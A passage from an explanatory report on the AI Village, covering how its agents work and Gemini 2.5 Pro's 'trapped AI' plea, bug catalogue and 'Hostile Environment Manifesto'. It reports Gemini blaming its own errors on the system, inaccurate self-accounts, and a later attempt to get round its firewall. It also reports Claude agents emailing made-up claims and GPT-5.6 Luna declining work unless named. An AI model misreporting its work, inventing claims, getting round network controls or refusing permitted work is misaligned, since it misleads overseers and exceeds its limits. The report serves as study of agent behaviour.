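# Despair and "trapped AI" messages in the AI Village and other long-running agent communities

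## How the AI Village runs its agents

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from competing companies each operate a computer, talk to one another in a group chat and work towards goals set by human staff. It has run on weekdays since April 2025, and anyone can watch live or past sessions on its website. Much of the work is mundane and involves websites, newsletters, puzzle games and many spreadsheets. But some agents have written about themselves in alarming terms. In July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help as a "trapped AI". *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's review for the organisers, reports that the same agent's complaints about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers.

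Distress language means text in which a model describes itself as desperate, trapped, broken or persecuted. Such text does not settle whether the model feels anything. Working out where it comes from requires knowing what input the model had at the time, and in the Village that input is an unusual mixture.

### The agent cycle

A language model takes in text, and usually images, and puts out text, so it cannot press a button by itself. An agent is a language model running in a loop inside software called a scaffold. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again. The scaffold also supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory.

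When an agent is trying to put a T-shirt on sale in an online shop, for example, the Village's server sends the model a prompt that includes a screenshot of the shop's page. The model replies in a fixed format, choosing one tool from a menu and filling in the details, such as where to click, what text to type, what command to run or what message to post to the chat. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's own Linux computer, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. This cycle repeats until the session ends. *How the AI Village works* described the process in June 2026; it is by Adam Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, the group that runs the Village. Gemini 2.5 Pro has averaged 176 computer actions an hour, about three a minute, according to AI Digest's profile page for the model, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

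The prompt opens with text by the staff that explains the agent's situation, lists its tools and repeats the current goal. The agent's memory follows, which consists of notes the agent wrote. The prompt ends with recent events, which are new chat messages from other agents, the agent's own latest actions, and its reasoning as it took them. So when an agent has spent the past half hour posting that its computer is broken, it rereads those posts before its next action, and the other agents in the room read them too.

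Agents have had trouble clicking accurately from the start. In *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, Binksmith said that older models from companies other than Anthropic were unreliable at counting pixels and missed what they were trying to click. The team gave those models a function that returns the coordinates of a button they describe. A year later, the Gemini agents' prompts still included instructions to use it before every click and never to make more than one tool call in a response.

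When an agent misses a button, the next screenshot shows the same unchanged page that it would if the button were broken, so the model has to decide which happened. Misattribution means blaming the environment for a failure that the agent caused, such as reporting a misclick as a bug. It seems to have been common in 2025. AI Digest's timeline of the Village records a week in September 2025 when the agents drifted from a debate tournament into cataloguing platform bugs, then found that they could not reproduce 48% of them. That figure may be inaccurate, because a model wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning about inaccuracies. Some of the bugs that the agents could not reproduce may also have been real but intermittent.

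Some of the complaints are true. According to the profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a model's summary, the agent had real trouble with text input and its browser, but was too quick to blame the tool without checking first. A report of a broken button therefore needs checking against the screenshots. In *AI Village dataset*, the public release of the logs, AI Digest likewise advises researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim.

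### Self-written memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hours of clicking and chatting would fill it. About every 40 actions, the scaffold therefore encourages the agent to use a "consolidate" tool, which prompts it to note down everything it wants to keep from its current context. The scaffold adds the new entry to the end of the existing notes and starts a fresh session, in which the agent sees the updated notes but not its full working history. When the notes grow past a set length, the agent has to rewrite them more briefly. Binksmith's team urges agents to keep as much as they can in these rewrites and rejects any that are absurdly short.

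In the 2025 interview, Binksmith described a looser first version, in which agents added a line of text to their notes after a chat message or a computer session and compressed the notes when they got too long. The agents were using this version a few weeks before the plea for help. In both versions, the model that does the work also writes and edits the notes, with no outside check on whether they are true.

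An agent's notes stay in its prompt when its goal changes, so an agent that spent June selling merchandise starts July's project with its conclusions from June. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the oldest agents, joined in April 2025 and had taken 358,414 computer actions in 10,281 sessions by late November 2026. That average of about 35 actions a session is roughly consistent with the 40-action rule, and implies that the agent has passed its notes on to a new session thousands of times.

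Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the Village's daily runs, thinks much of the trouble starts with the agents' memory. Binksmith mentions agents that simply forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, worries more about notes that look settled when they are not. Within a session, an agent can often catch a mistake by checking its action log. But after its notes have been shortened several times, only the conclusion is left, without the doubts that should have accompanied it, and the agent takes it as given in the next session. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models in the Village, described its own case this way: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

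Tekofsky describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, during a contest to run merchandise stores in the summer of 2025, logged repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that the next misclick would also be a system bug. In forty actions, an agent misclicks a few times and records the misses as software faults. The prompt for its next session then describes the software as faulty, so the agent takes any new miss as confirmation.

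An agent's notes can preserve its way of working as well as its beliefs. AI Digest's profile page *GPT-5.6 Luna* reproduces part of that agent's memory from 4 December 2026, just after the staff had told the agents to maximise their own joy. In these notes, Luna plans to stay silent as a rule unless a request names it explicitly, and warns that the goal does not itself authorise work. Its computer sessions that week have titles such as "Await a bounded Luna-specific request". Luna had been declining things on similar grounds for months. Claude Opus 4.7's memory consists mostly of technical rules, including one, shown in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, to consolidate its memory every 15 to 25 turns, well before the scaffold would prompt it. In its notes from November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes its recent work as a transformation "forged in public failure".

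Agents have one way to look beyond their notes, which is a search tool. They ask a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the chat transcript for that period and answers. This helps with forgotten facts but is less useful against misattribution, because the transcript contains only what agents wrote about their screens, not the screens themselves. Kozobarich also found that agents mostly fail to use the records they have.

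All this limits what the Village can show about any one model. The Village normally runs one instance of each model, with one history of notes, so an observer cannot tell whether a behavior is a trait of the model or a result of what it happened to write down in its first weeks. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same pattern of bug reports, but leaves the question open. The team did once run a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, and over four months noticed no major difference in competence between the two. That is mildly reassuring about the scaffold, but the comparison covered only one capable model and did not test mood.

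### Who runs the Village, and when

AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, runs the AI Village. Binksmith announced the experiment in April 2025 in *Introducing the AI Village*. It began with four agents and one instruction, to raise as much money for charity as they could. The Village now runs more agents for more hours, and its running costs had reached about $10,000 a month by June 2026.

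| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

The eight-hour day runs from 9am to 5pm Pacific time, according to the current version of AI Digest's *AI Village FAQ*. This schedule probably began around the start of July 2026, as GPT-5.6 Luna has averaged about eight active hours a day since joining on 9 July. It was in force on 4 December 2026. A chart on Luna's profile lists 38 models, but some may have left, so the exact size of the line-up on that date is uncertain. The models come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers, among others, and some are much older than others. In November, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined in the Village's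 first month, was working on a project led by Claude Fable 5.2, according to the notes in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5*.

Agents seldom leave the Village. Some leave when their developer shuts the model down. The staff have also retired a few, including xAI's Grok 4, which could not use the tools, and OpenAI's o3, which kept spreading invented information for months. A retired agent can come back with its memory intact.

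The Village dates events by day number, counting calendar days from Day 1, which was 2 April 2025 (Binksmith gives the launch as 1 April). Weekends count even when no agent is running, so a goal that filled the working week of 18 August 2025 covers Days 139 to 143, and the next one starts on Day 146. Day 447 is 22 June 2026.

### Goals, rooms and human contact

Staff usually set a new goal on a Monday by posting in the chat. Some goals are collaborative, some are competitive, and occasionally the agents choose their own. Many last a week, but some run much longer. On 6 July 2026 each agent received a separate target to maximise, such as newsletter subscribers or daily players of a game, and that goal was still running on 5 November, according to the notes in AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The next goal was a census of the world's AI agents, followed by "Maximize your own joy", which AI Digest's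 *Claude Opus 4.5* dates to 1–11 December.

The staff split the chat into rooms when more than a dozen agents were talking at once. One room, #best, holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model. The other agents, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, go to #rest. The staff wanted to watch the newest models "undistracted by their less capable predecessors", as Binksmith put it. As a side effect, an agent's complaints no longer reach everyone by default. The split is not permanent. Staff moved all the agents into a single room for a week in June 2026, and in early December Luna recorded in its notes that it was again in a general room and the others were empty.

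At first, human viewers could also write in the chat. They helped agents get unstuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. The staff closed the chat to viewers in summer 2025, but accounts differ on when. Tekofsky puts it midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to mid-July, while Binksmith says the chat was open from April to August. The plea for help falls between the two closing dates, so it is unclear how much strangers could have been prompting the agent at the time. Outsiders could still reach the agents after the chat closed, because the agents browse the web and receive emails from people.

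Agents now need staff approval before emailing a stranger or posting on a site meant for humans. They must submit the recipient and the text, and the staff approve only messages they expect to be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first. The rule followed embarrassing incidents in late 2025, when Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing made-up claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game.

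Otherwise the staff try to avoid intervening. In June 2026, when the agents ran for 20 hours a week, Binksmith said the staff usually sent one opening message and one to four steering messages. They step in to fix technical faults or to explain something about the scaffold that they forgot to mention. They also step in when agents stray very far from the goal, though they often wait to see what happens. Idle agents also get an automated nudge, which Kozobarich says was added because agents kept quitting early.

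Staff sometimes intervene with a single agent. On 3 November 2026, a staff member told Gemini 3.1 Pro to stop posting on Twitter because its messages had become repetitive. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the June goal that brought everyone into one room, opened with a message telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that staff had noticed it was struggling. By then, the agent had been stuck for weeks, according to the model-written summary of the goal.

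## The July 2025 plea for help

Gemini 2.5 Pro published its plea on 9 July 2025, two weeks into a contest in which four agents each ran an online merchandise store. Its own store had been open for about a week. Gemini wrote that its computer was breaking down and that it was cut off from all help. Staff later traced most of the trouble to the agent's own mistakes, but also found one real fault.

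### The contest

Binksmith started the contest on 26 June (Day 86) and told the agents that whoever's store made the most profit would win. Gemini's rivals were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the timeline entry for the goal, lists 31 hours of running time for the whole contest, or about two hours each weekday until the deadline on 15 July. The agents had run for roughly 20 hours of the contest by the day of the plea, so the "days or weeks" of failure Gemini writes about were days of about two hours each.

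All four agents looked into print-on-demand companies, which make a shirt or mug only once a customer orders it. The agents soon ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The two Claudes asked viewers in the chat to solve theirs, and viewers did. Gemini spent its first session comparing two companies and chose Printful. It then failed to complete the sign-up form and blamed Firefox's password manager. Gemini described these early days in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, a retrospective that AI Digest published with corrections from its staff.

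On 27 June, viewers flooded the chat with invented market news, including swings in squirrel merchandise, a subsidy for Japanese bears and a boom in goldfish. Gemini dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. According to the staff, it was the only agent that ended up selling merchandise based on these trends.

Like Gemini, Opus had trouble clicking. It spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that did nothing, until a chat user called paleink pointed out on 30 June that the store's name was too long. Opus published a product and reported its first sale the same day.

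Sometime after that, the staff closed the chat to viewers to see what the agents would do without human advice. By the day of the plea, strangers could evidently no longer prompt Gemini there. Larissa Schiavo, an outside volunteer who came to help the next day, found the chat disabled and needed a workaround from staff to get in. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) includes Schiavo's account of that visit. Binksmith announced on 16 July that the chat had reopened.

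Gemini's complaints continued throughout. On 1 July it reported that every attempt to continue in Printful opened XPaint, a drawing program. On 8 July it reported that it could not open its home folder, where it kept its designs. Its terminal, the window for typing commands, failed next, and then its browser. At 18:08 on 9 July, a few minutes into the day's session, it reported that Gmail had failed too. It published the plea at 18:10 or 18:15 (the two AI Digest accounts differ).

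The agent was working again on 10 July, after people stepped in, and its bear T-shirt went on sale at about the same time. Binksmith took the final results from the agents' Printful accounts and posted them on 16 July. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces the message. The last column below shows what each agent had thought.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Actual orders | Orders the agent thought it had |
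|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | Apparently none |

So three of the four agents were wrong about their own stores. The model-written timeline entry for the contest repeats all three mistakes. According to the entry, Opus had 40 orders, o3 had no sales and Gemini never listed a product. The model seems to have accepted the agents' posts without checking them. The Printful accounts contradict Gemini's version of events.

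### The text of the plea

Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a website where anyone can post an article without verifying an email address. Carrigan (2025) reproduced a long extract in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*.

Gemini addressed the message to "anyone who can see this" and introduced itself by name as a competitor in the AI Village. It called the article "a last resort, a message in a bottle". It wrote that system failures had left it unable to create a product or ask the administrators for help through normal channels. It described its virtual machine, the simulated computer it works on, as being in "advanced, cascading failure" and itself as "completely isolated". It blamed a "fundamentally broken environment" rather than its own strategy or effort. It hoped that someone from AI Digest or the Village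 community would find the article, and ended with "Please, if you are reading this, help me."

By "trapped", Gemini means that it can't get its computer to work. It wants a person to fix the machine so that it can get back to selling T-shirts. The title suggests an AI that wants to be let out of something, but in the extract Gemini does not claim to be conscious or mistreated, or ask for freedom from its developer or the Village.

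The adjectives in the plea still need explaining, since an agent can report a broken button in one plain sentence. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says that Gemini had trouble with the interface, concluded that it was trapped and got into "a fairly dramatic persona".

Carrigan, who writes about AI in higher education, first wondered whether this was the earliest well-documented case of a language model posting a public message that nobody had directly told it to write. A check with GPT-5 Pro found precedents, including GPT-4chan, a model that made about 30,000 posts on the 4chan forum in 2022, and ChaosGPT, an agent that tweeted without human approval in 2023. The format of Gemini's message does seem to have been unusual, since it was a long plea for help written by a leading model operating a whole desktop computer.

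### Claimed faults and actual faults

AI Digest's editors conclude in their notes on the retrospective that most of the "bugs" were Gemini's mistakes. It tended to misclick and fill in fields wrongly, then blame the system. Zak, a staff member, had similarly concluded on 10 July that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing the function that returns a button's coordinates. But the editors did not go through the complaints one by one, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

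| Date | Gemini's complaint | What staff found, or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form | The password manager was not the cause |
| 1 July | XPaint opened whenever it tried to continue | No specific finding |
| Undated | Printful's "Publish" button did not respond | No specific finding |
| 8 July | Its home folder became inaccessible | No specific finding |
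| By 9 July | Its terminal broke | The terminal scaffold did have a fault "at one point" |
| By 9 July | Its browser broke | It published an article on the web minutes later |
| 9 July | Gmail failed, so it could not email for help | It had already emailed the help desk, and it ignored the reply |
| 17 July | Printful's "Continue" button refused to work | It had set a price below Printful's own cost |

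Some of the unexplained complaints have likely explanations. A click on the wrong icon may well open a drawing program. The timeline entry also records a complaint that Gmail was merging subject lines into the recipient field, which is how it looks when someone types the subject into the wrong box. The "Publish" button may not have worked because the form rejected a bad entry, as happened to Opus with its store name and later to Gemini with its price. These are guesses, and they don't explain the inaccessible home folder, which misclicks seem unlikely to have caused. That problem may have involved the terminal.

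The terminal fault deserves more weight than it usually gets. Tekofsky's summary of Gemini's two weeks, "it was just misclicking", goes slightly too far. The editors don't date the fault, but in Schiavo's account Gemini confirmed on 10 July that the terminal was working again, so it had probably failed around the time of the plea. If so, one of the agent's main tools really did break, after two weeks in which Gemini had wrongly blamed its own errors on the computer. Gemini would have had little reason to treat this failure differently from the others.

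The weakest claim in the plea is that Gemini was cut off from help. Gemini had written to the help desk, staff had answered, and Gemini had not acted on the answer. Gemini must also have had some access to the web, or it could not have published the plea. Readers could easily miss this. Carrigan, for example, warned against treating such messages as accurate accounts of failure, but repeated as fact that Gemini had been unable to use Gmail.

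One part of the claim is true. Gemini wrote that it could not ask for help "through normal channels", and the staff had closed the most useful channel, the chat. On 30 June, a chat user had helped Opus past a problem it had failed to solve for over an hour, but by 9 July viewers could no longer help Gemini in this way.

Gemini's claim that it could not compete is also partly right. According to the editors, it set up its first Printful store 13 days before the contest ended and uploaded the T-shirt five days before the end, or on about 2 July and 10 July. It had therefore been running a store for a week when it declared itself out of the competition. But it seems to have uploaded the T-shirt only after the plea, which fits Tekofsky's statement that the agent spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. "I cannot create a product" was a fair description of the result so far, even though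 Gemini was mostly wrong about the cause.

### Gemini's account of itself

Gemini's retrospective, written after the results came out on 16 July, offers a rare chance to check an agent's testimony. AI Digest made only minor edits to the text and put corrections in separate notes, so readers can compare Gemini's errors with the corrections.

Gemini's account has the right profit figures, puts the main events in the right order, and includes Zak's unflattering diagnosis. Its errors are mostly about causes and about how far behind Gemini was. Gemini says it could not sign up because of the password manager. It says Opus adopted a "dark overlord" persona while Gemini was still trying to create an account, but Opus did so, at a user's suggestion, only after Gemini's store was open. It says it raced to list its T-shirt "with only a day left", when it had five days. It also says it settled on Redbubble,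 another print-on-demand site, but as far as the editors know, it never managed to open a store there.

Most of these errors make for a better story than what happened. They shift blame to the computer, put the rivals further ahead, and make the rescue later and narrower than it was. A language model may simply write this way when someone asks it for an account of an adventure, so the errors aren't good evidence that the model was trying to look blameless.

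The editors did not catch every error, so a statement they left without a note may still be wrong. For example, they did not correct Gemini's description of Schiavo as one of "our human administrators". In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes a different connection. Schiavo was working with Eleos AI Research, a group concerned with whether AI systems could be conscious or suffer, and had volunteered in June to read the agents' story aloud at an event they organised in a San Francisco park.

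The account is weakest on misattribution. Gemini lists its failed clicks as bugs, reports Zak's finding that its own misclicks were to blame, then goes straight back to blaming "more bugs on other platforms". The account ends with a joke about giving its $22 to a project for browser stability. Gemini could repeat Zak's explanation but did not apply it to new problems. On 17 July, a week after Zak had explained the problem, Gemini emailed the help desk about "critical" issues that came from its own pricing.

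Carrigan quotes Schiavo's warning that nobody should take a model's reports about itself at face value. Schiavo compares interviews with models about their welfare to photographs from the 1820s, in which hours of exposure produced a blurred image that was still better than none. Gemini was wrong about whether it could send email, which staff could check, but nobody could check whether it was desperate. Because it was so unreliable about email, its word alone is weak evidence that it was desperate, although that doesn't show the claim is false.

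### What the other agents contributed

The published accounts contain no evidence that another agent proposed the plea or helped write it, but the group supplied some of its material.

Gemini compared itself with the other agents, writing, "My competitors are pulling further and further ahead while I am stuck." It knew about them largely from their posts, and some of the success they reported was not real. Opus advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5% until o3 went through the checkout and published an article showing that there was no such discount. Gemini dates this to 14 July, five days after the plea, but the timeline entry gives Day 109, a Saturday after the contest had ended. In the retrospective, Gemini describes Sonnet as securing marketing collaborations at the time, but Sonnet's outreach emails had bounced and its advertising campaign never launched. If the timeline entry is right,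 o3 got its store running only around 8 July, later than Gemini.

Gemini probably found its outlet, Telegraph, through the group too. After staff confirmed on 3 July that the agents had no money for advertising, Opus found the site and went on to publish more than 25 marketing articles there, including one whose headline began "BREAKING: 9 Orders in ONE HOUR!" The agents kept swapping technical tips even though they were competing, so Gemini may well have learned of Telegraph from Opus, though the published accounts don't show that it did. Either way, urgent public articles were already familiar in that chat, because Opus had used them to sell stickers before Gemini used one to ask for a repair.

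The contest explains some of the wording, since Gemini describes its troubles throughout as losing. But Gemini's misattribution continued without a contest. On 16 and 17 July, when the agents had a holiday with no competition, it still blamed every obstacle on platform bugs. The record of those two days mentions no second plea. That might be because the pressure of the race was gone, but the chat had also reopened, so Gemini could ask someone for help, and the holiday lasted only about four hours of running time.

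o3's experience is a useful comparison, because it was in the same race and was also doing badly. Reddit's moderation software removed every post it tried to make, Hacker News locked it out and it thought it had sold nothing. It published three articles on Telegraph, one of them the exposé of Opus's discount, and the timeline entry records no plea for help from it. Losing to visible rivals, with a public outlet to hand, was evidently not enough to produce one.

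## The same agent's complaints from late 2025 to November 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept reporting faults after the merchandise contest, but its explanation for them changed. In July 2025 it wrote that its computer was broken. By June 2026 it was writing that an intelligent adversary was attacking it through the system. It withdrew that claim and spent four months writing serial fiction and poems. In November it wrote a calm farewell after hearing that Google might be retiring its model.

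The most reliable evidence for this period is the agent's own chat messages and notes, at least as a record of what it wrote. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, another outside observer, quotes many of them up to early 2026. The two call their essay far from rigorous, and it gives few dates. For most of 2026, the only connected account is a set of summaries by Claude models. AI Digest warns researchers that these models cannot see inside the computer sessions, so a summary that describes Gemini's command line as broken may just be repeating what Gemini posted.

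| Period | Episode | The agent's own words | Source of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 to 9 December | Bug catalogue | Names of bugs, notes | Outside observers |
| 19 December 2025 | Chess withdrawal | One dated chat message, phrases from its complaint | Outside observers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| June 2026 | Manifesto | Phrases from the manifesto, chat messages | Village staff, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
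| July to early November 2026 | Serials and poems | A few chat lines | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| November 2026, before the 11th | "Vanished" repositories, farewell | Two sentences about the farewell | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| From 11 November 2026 | Agent census | Notes, chat lines | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

### The bug catalogue

In the second half of 2025, Gemini began naming its bugs, with names such as "The Schrodinger's Repository", "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell" and "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". Kozobarich and Horwitz call Gemini the Village's self-appointed "Bug Czar". It led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 bugs. When the goal was to write for Substack, a newsletter platform, it published 17 posts, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". Gemini had already used the phrase "cascading failure" to describe its computer in the July plea.

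One entry in the catalogue, the "chat-to-calculator bug", began when Gemini started seeing a chat icon on its toolbar that did not exist. When it clicked where it thought the icon was, the calculator opened. It also reported receiving messages through the imaginary icon, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it could not reach them. It had contradicted itself in the same way in July, when it published an article on the web saying that it was cut off.

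Gemini's wording was also changing. In the plea, it had blamed a "fundamentally broken environment". In the catalogue, it described "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers". It also complained that its environment was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than those of the other agents. It may have been right that it faced more obstacles, since an agent that misclicks more than its peers runs into more of them. But calling the barriers adaptive implied that something was responding to the agent, not just that its computer was broken. Gemini had not yet said who or what was responsible.

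Gemini was not always helpless. During the goal to reduce global poverty, which began on 20 October 2025, it appointed itself coordinator and sent other agents messages such as "Your goal is countermanded". It told one agent that it would wait until that agent took responsibility for a document and fixed it.

Gemini rejected its catalogue of named failures on 9 December (Day 252), when Binksmith told the agents that most of their problems were user error. In its notes, it called the event "The Great Misinterpretation" and the failures "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". It then spent the next two and a half days on the transfer of a single file. According to a summary on AI Digest's Village timeline, an email never arrived, links to a shared drive refused to connect and a download tool was missing from the computer. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model, eventually sent the file through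 the chat as 24 pieces of text. Some of those obstacles may have been real, so user error may not explain all of them. The summary is not fully reliable, because it describes Gemini as trying to receive the file but quotes another timeline entry in which Gemini was trying to send it.

### The message it could not stop repeating

According to AI Digest's profile, Gemini also posted near-identical messages beginning "I will wait" hundreds of times when something blocked it. It sometimes noticed that it was repeating itself. In one message it wrote that it was in a loop and that the only way out was "to act, not talk", but it ended that message with "I will wait."

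After one failed attempt to stop, the agent blamed a "compulsion" whose "subconscious nature is profound". It wrote that the compulsion could take over its deliberate efforts to correct itself and make them part of the failure. Kozobarich and Horwitz call such episodes doom spirals.

This time, Gemini was roughly right about the cause. It blamed its own behavior, not the chat software or the staff. Knowing this didn't help, because each new diagnosis gave it another message to reread, so correcting its habit of misattribution would probably not have solved the whole problem. There is no reason to take the psychological language literally, however. A language model has no obvious way to observe whether a repeated output is "subconscious", and people often write this way about habits they can't break.

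### Withdrawal from the chess tournament

On 15 December 2025, six days after the staff's correction, the agents began a chess tournament on Lichess, a free chess website. Most of them struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 28 sessions in a row failing to make a move by clicking, according to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*. It then switched to Lichess's API, which lets programs send moves as typed commands, and finished with 91 moves. Nearly every agent made the same switch within hours. GPT-5 never managed to log in.

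Gemini wrote to the help desk on 19 December, the last day, about "game-breaking bugs". The staff replied that with so little time left, Gemini could just do its best with workarounds. Gemini had ignored the help desk's reply in July, but it took offence at this one. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it accused the staff of not taking its report seriously, called their behavior "deeply disappointing" and decided that the only logical move was to quit.

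The API was an available workaround. Gemini knew about it because, in the first days of the tournament, it had tried to set up API access for DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent that could not use the website. The access code Gemini generated was invalid. It is unclear whether Gemini considered using the API for its own games.

After withdrawing, Gemini took on the role of "historian" and compared itself to Cassandra, the priestess of Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. At 21:56 that day, it posted that Opus's 91 moves were the "ultimate, irrefutable monument to the platform's complete collapse". The reasoning is strange, since 91 successful moves are good evidence that Lichess was working.

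In its displayed thinking from that week, Gemini sounds as if it was enjoying itself. While watching the others struggle, it looked forward to "fresh disasters, I mean developments". But Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that observers were reading a reasoning summary, paraphrased by a smaller model. Both of Google's agents had suddenly started swearing and saying "easy peasy" in their thoughts, and some thoughts opened with a reminder that the user wanted the writer to be Gemini 2.5 that day.

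The difference matters because the displayed thoughts often treated problems as misclicks, while the chat messages kept reporting bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz suggest that Gemini may have known it was misclicking and chosen to say otherwise. But a model paraphrasing Gemini's thoughts in a breezy style could produce the same mismatch, so the mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty. The persecution language also appears in Gemini's chat messages and notes, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the displayed thoughts.

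### The Hostile Environment Manifesto

By June 2026, Gemini was blaming a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". It logged what it called "irrefutable proof" of this adversary in a document titled the "Hostile Environment Manifesto". *Saving Gemini*, which Tekofsky wrote for the AI Village staff in July 2026, quotes these phrases. Gemini also built a simulation that let visitors experience the hostile environment. At some point it also accused other agents of sabotage over what the profile describes as innocent proposals to change shared code.

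In the week before 22 June, the agents were playing text adventures, old computer games in which the player types commands. According to AI Digest's timeline summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, Gemini did not officially play its game, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and instead documented 58 "systemic hostile attacks" on its environment. It's not clear whether Gemini numbered the attacks or Claude counted the posts.

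Even if the count is right, ordinary misclicks and slow pages could easily account for 58 attacks in a week. The Village was running about 20 hours a week, so that is roughly one attack every 20 minutes, or one for every 60 actions at Gemini's average pace.

Gemini kept ending its reports with "The watch is unbroken". An agent trying to help it on 22 June wrote that this had been its phrase "for weeks now". The phrase makes Gemini sound like a sentry, whereas in the plea it had been waiting for rescue. Its behavior fits that change. Tekofsky describes the Gemini of 2025 as an agent that "often despaired and gave up", but in June 2026 it was working hard on a project it had chosen.

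That project was to publish the manifesto on Hyphanet, a network that resists censorship by spreading pieces of each page across its users' computers. When Gemini could not install Hyphanet, it announced a "Total System Lockdown". On 22 June it searched the web for a program that would let it change its computer's firewall settings. The search worked, and Gemini reported that it had "bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary's filtering was "clearly keyword-based". Gemini took both the failed installation and the successful search as evidence of a blockade, so almost any result would have seemed to support its theory.

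The belief could have done some damage, because Gemini was looking for tools to "dismantle the firewall", which was behaving normally. It dropped the idea that afternoon, after the other agents persuaded it to run basic network tests. Several agents then typed into Gemini's terminal at the same time and garbled the commands for installing Hyphanet. They eventually got it running, and Gemini used it to publish a page retracting its theory. The manifesto, Gemini's reason for wanting the network, apparently never appeared there.

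*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a later staff post, says Gemini was in a "despair state" in 2025 and an "adjacent beleaguered state" in 2026. The post concludes that despair pushed the agent into misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what the people running it wanted. Abandoning its goal and targeting its own firewall would fit that description. It is harder to establish which came first, because Gemini could equally have started with a false belief and written in a beleaguered tone because of it.

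The same model sounded quite different when AI Digest gave it a questionnaire in a direct conversation, outside the Village's sessions. Asked what it would like added to the Village, Gemini suggested a shared space for experiments and a "Village Radio" where agents could broadcast their thoughts. It did not ask for a working computer or mention an enemy. The questions were playful, and AI Digest doesn't give the date or say whether Gemini had its notes in the prompt. Still, the answers suggest that the model does not bring up these complaints every time it talks about the Village.

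### Serial fiction and poems

After June, Gemini accepted the Village's goals again. It still had trouble with its computer, and the staff wrote in AI Village's account that "everything is now a bug". On 6 July its individual goal became a web serial. Almost everything known about the next four months comes from AI Digest's profile, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

According to the profile, Gemini pasted its chapters into the chat because its shell, the program that runs typed commands, was broken. Claude Opus 4.8 laid them out, retitled them, caught the continuity errors and published them. By mid-October, they had produced *The Unwanted Hero*, *Echoes of the Real* and a spin-off, totaling more than 3,000 chapters. Gemini then took *The Weaver's Apprentice* from chapter 123 to chapter 567 in about three days, or about 18 chapters an hour if it was writing for the full eight hours a day.

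Gemini next wrote a poetry collection, *A Book of Small Lights*. It reached poem 1,000 on 30 October and passed 4,400 by 6 November, about 85 poems an hour over a working week. It worked through themes such as virtues, sauces and farm tools. The totals may be inflated, because Claude kept finding duplicate titles and Gemini rewrote one poem, "The Financier", at least 23 times. Gemini seems to have been repeating itself as it had before, but with more pleasant content.

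A failing terminal was one of the problems behind Gemini's plea in July 2025. A year later Gemini had a broken shell, but the profile records no plea or manifesto about it. Gemini called its workaround a virtue. The workaround apparently involved the "echo" command, which prints text in a terminal, so the shell must still have worked in part. Files also vanished, and a "hard reset" destroyed chapters.

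The simplest explanation for Gemini's better mood is that it could still do its job. Writing a chapter requires no clicking, and Claude handled the tasks that did. But by then Gemini's notes also contained the June retraction, so either change could explain the improvement.

Gemini remained somewhat suspicious. It once warned that someone was publishing an "unauthorized" fake serial. The serial turned out to be Gemini's own work, and it retracted the warning.

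### The missing repositories and the farewell

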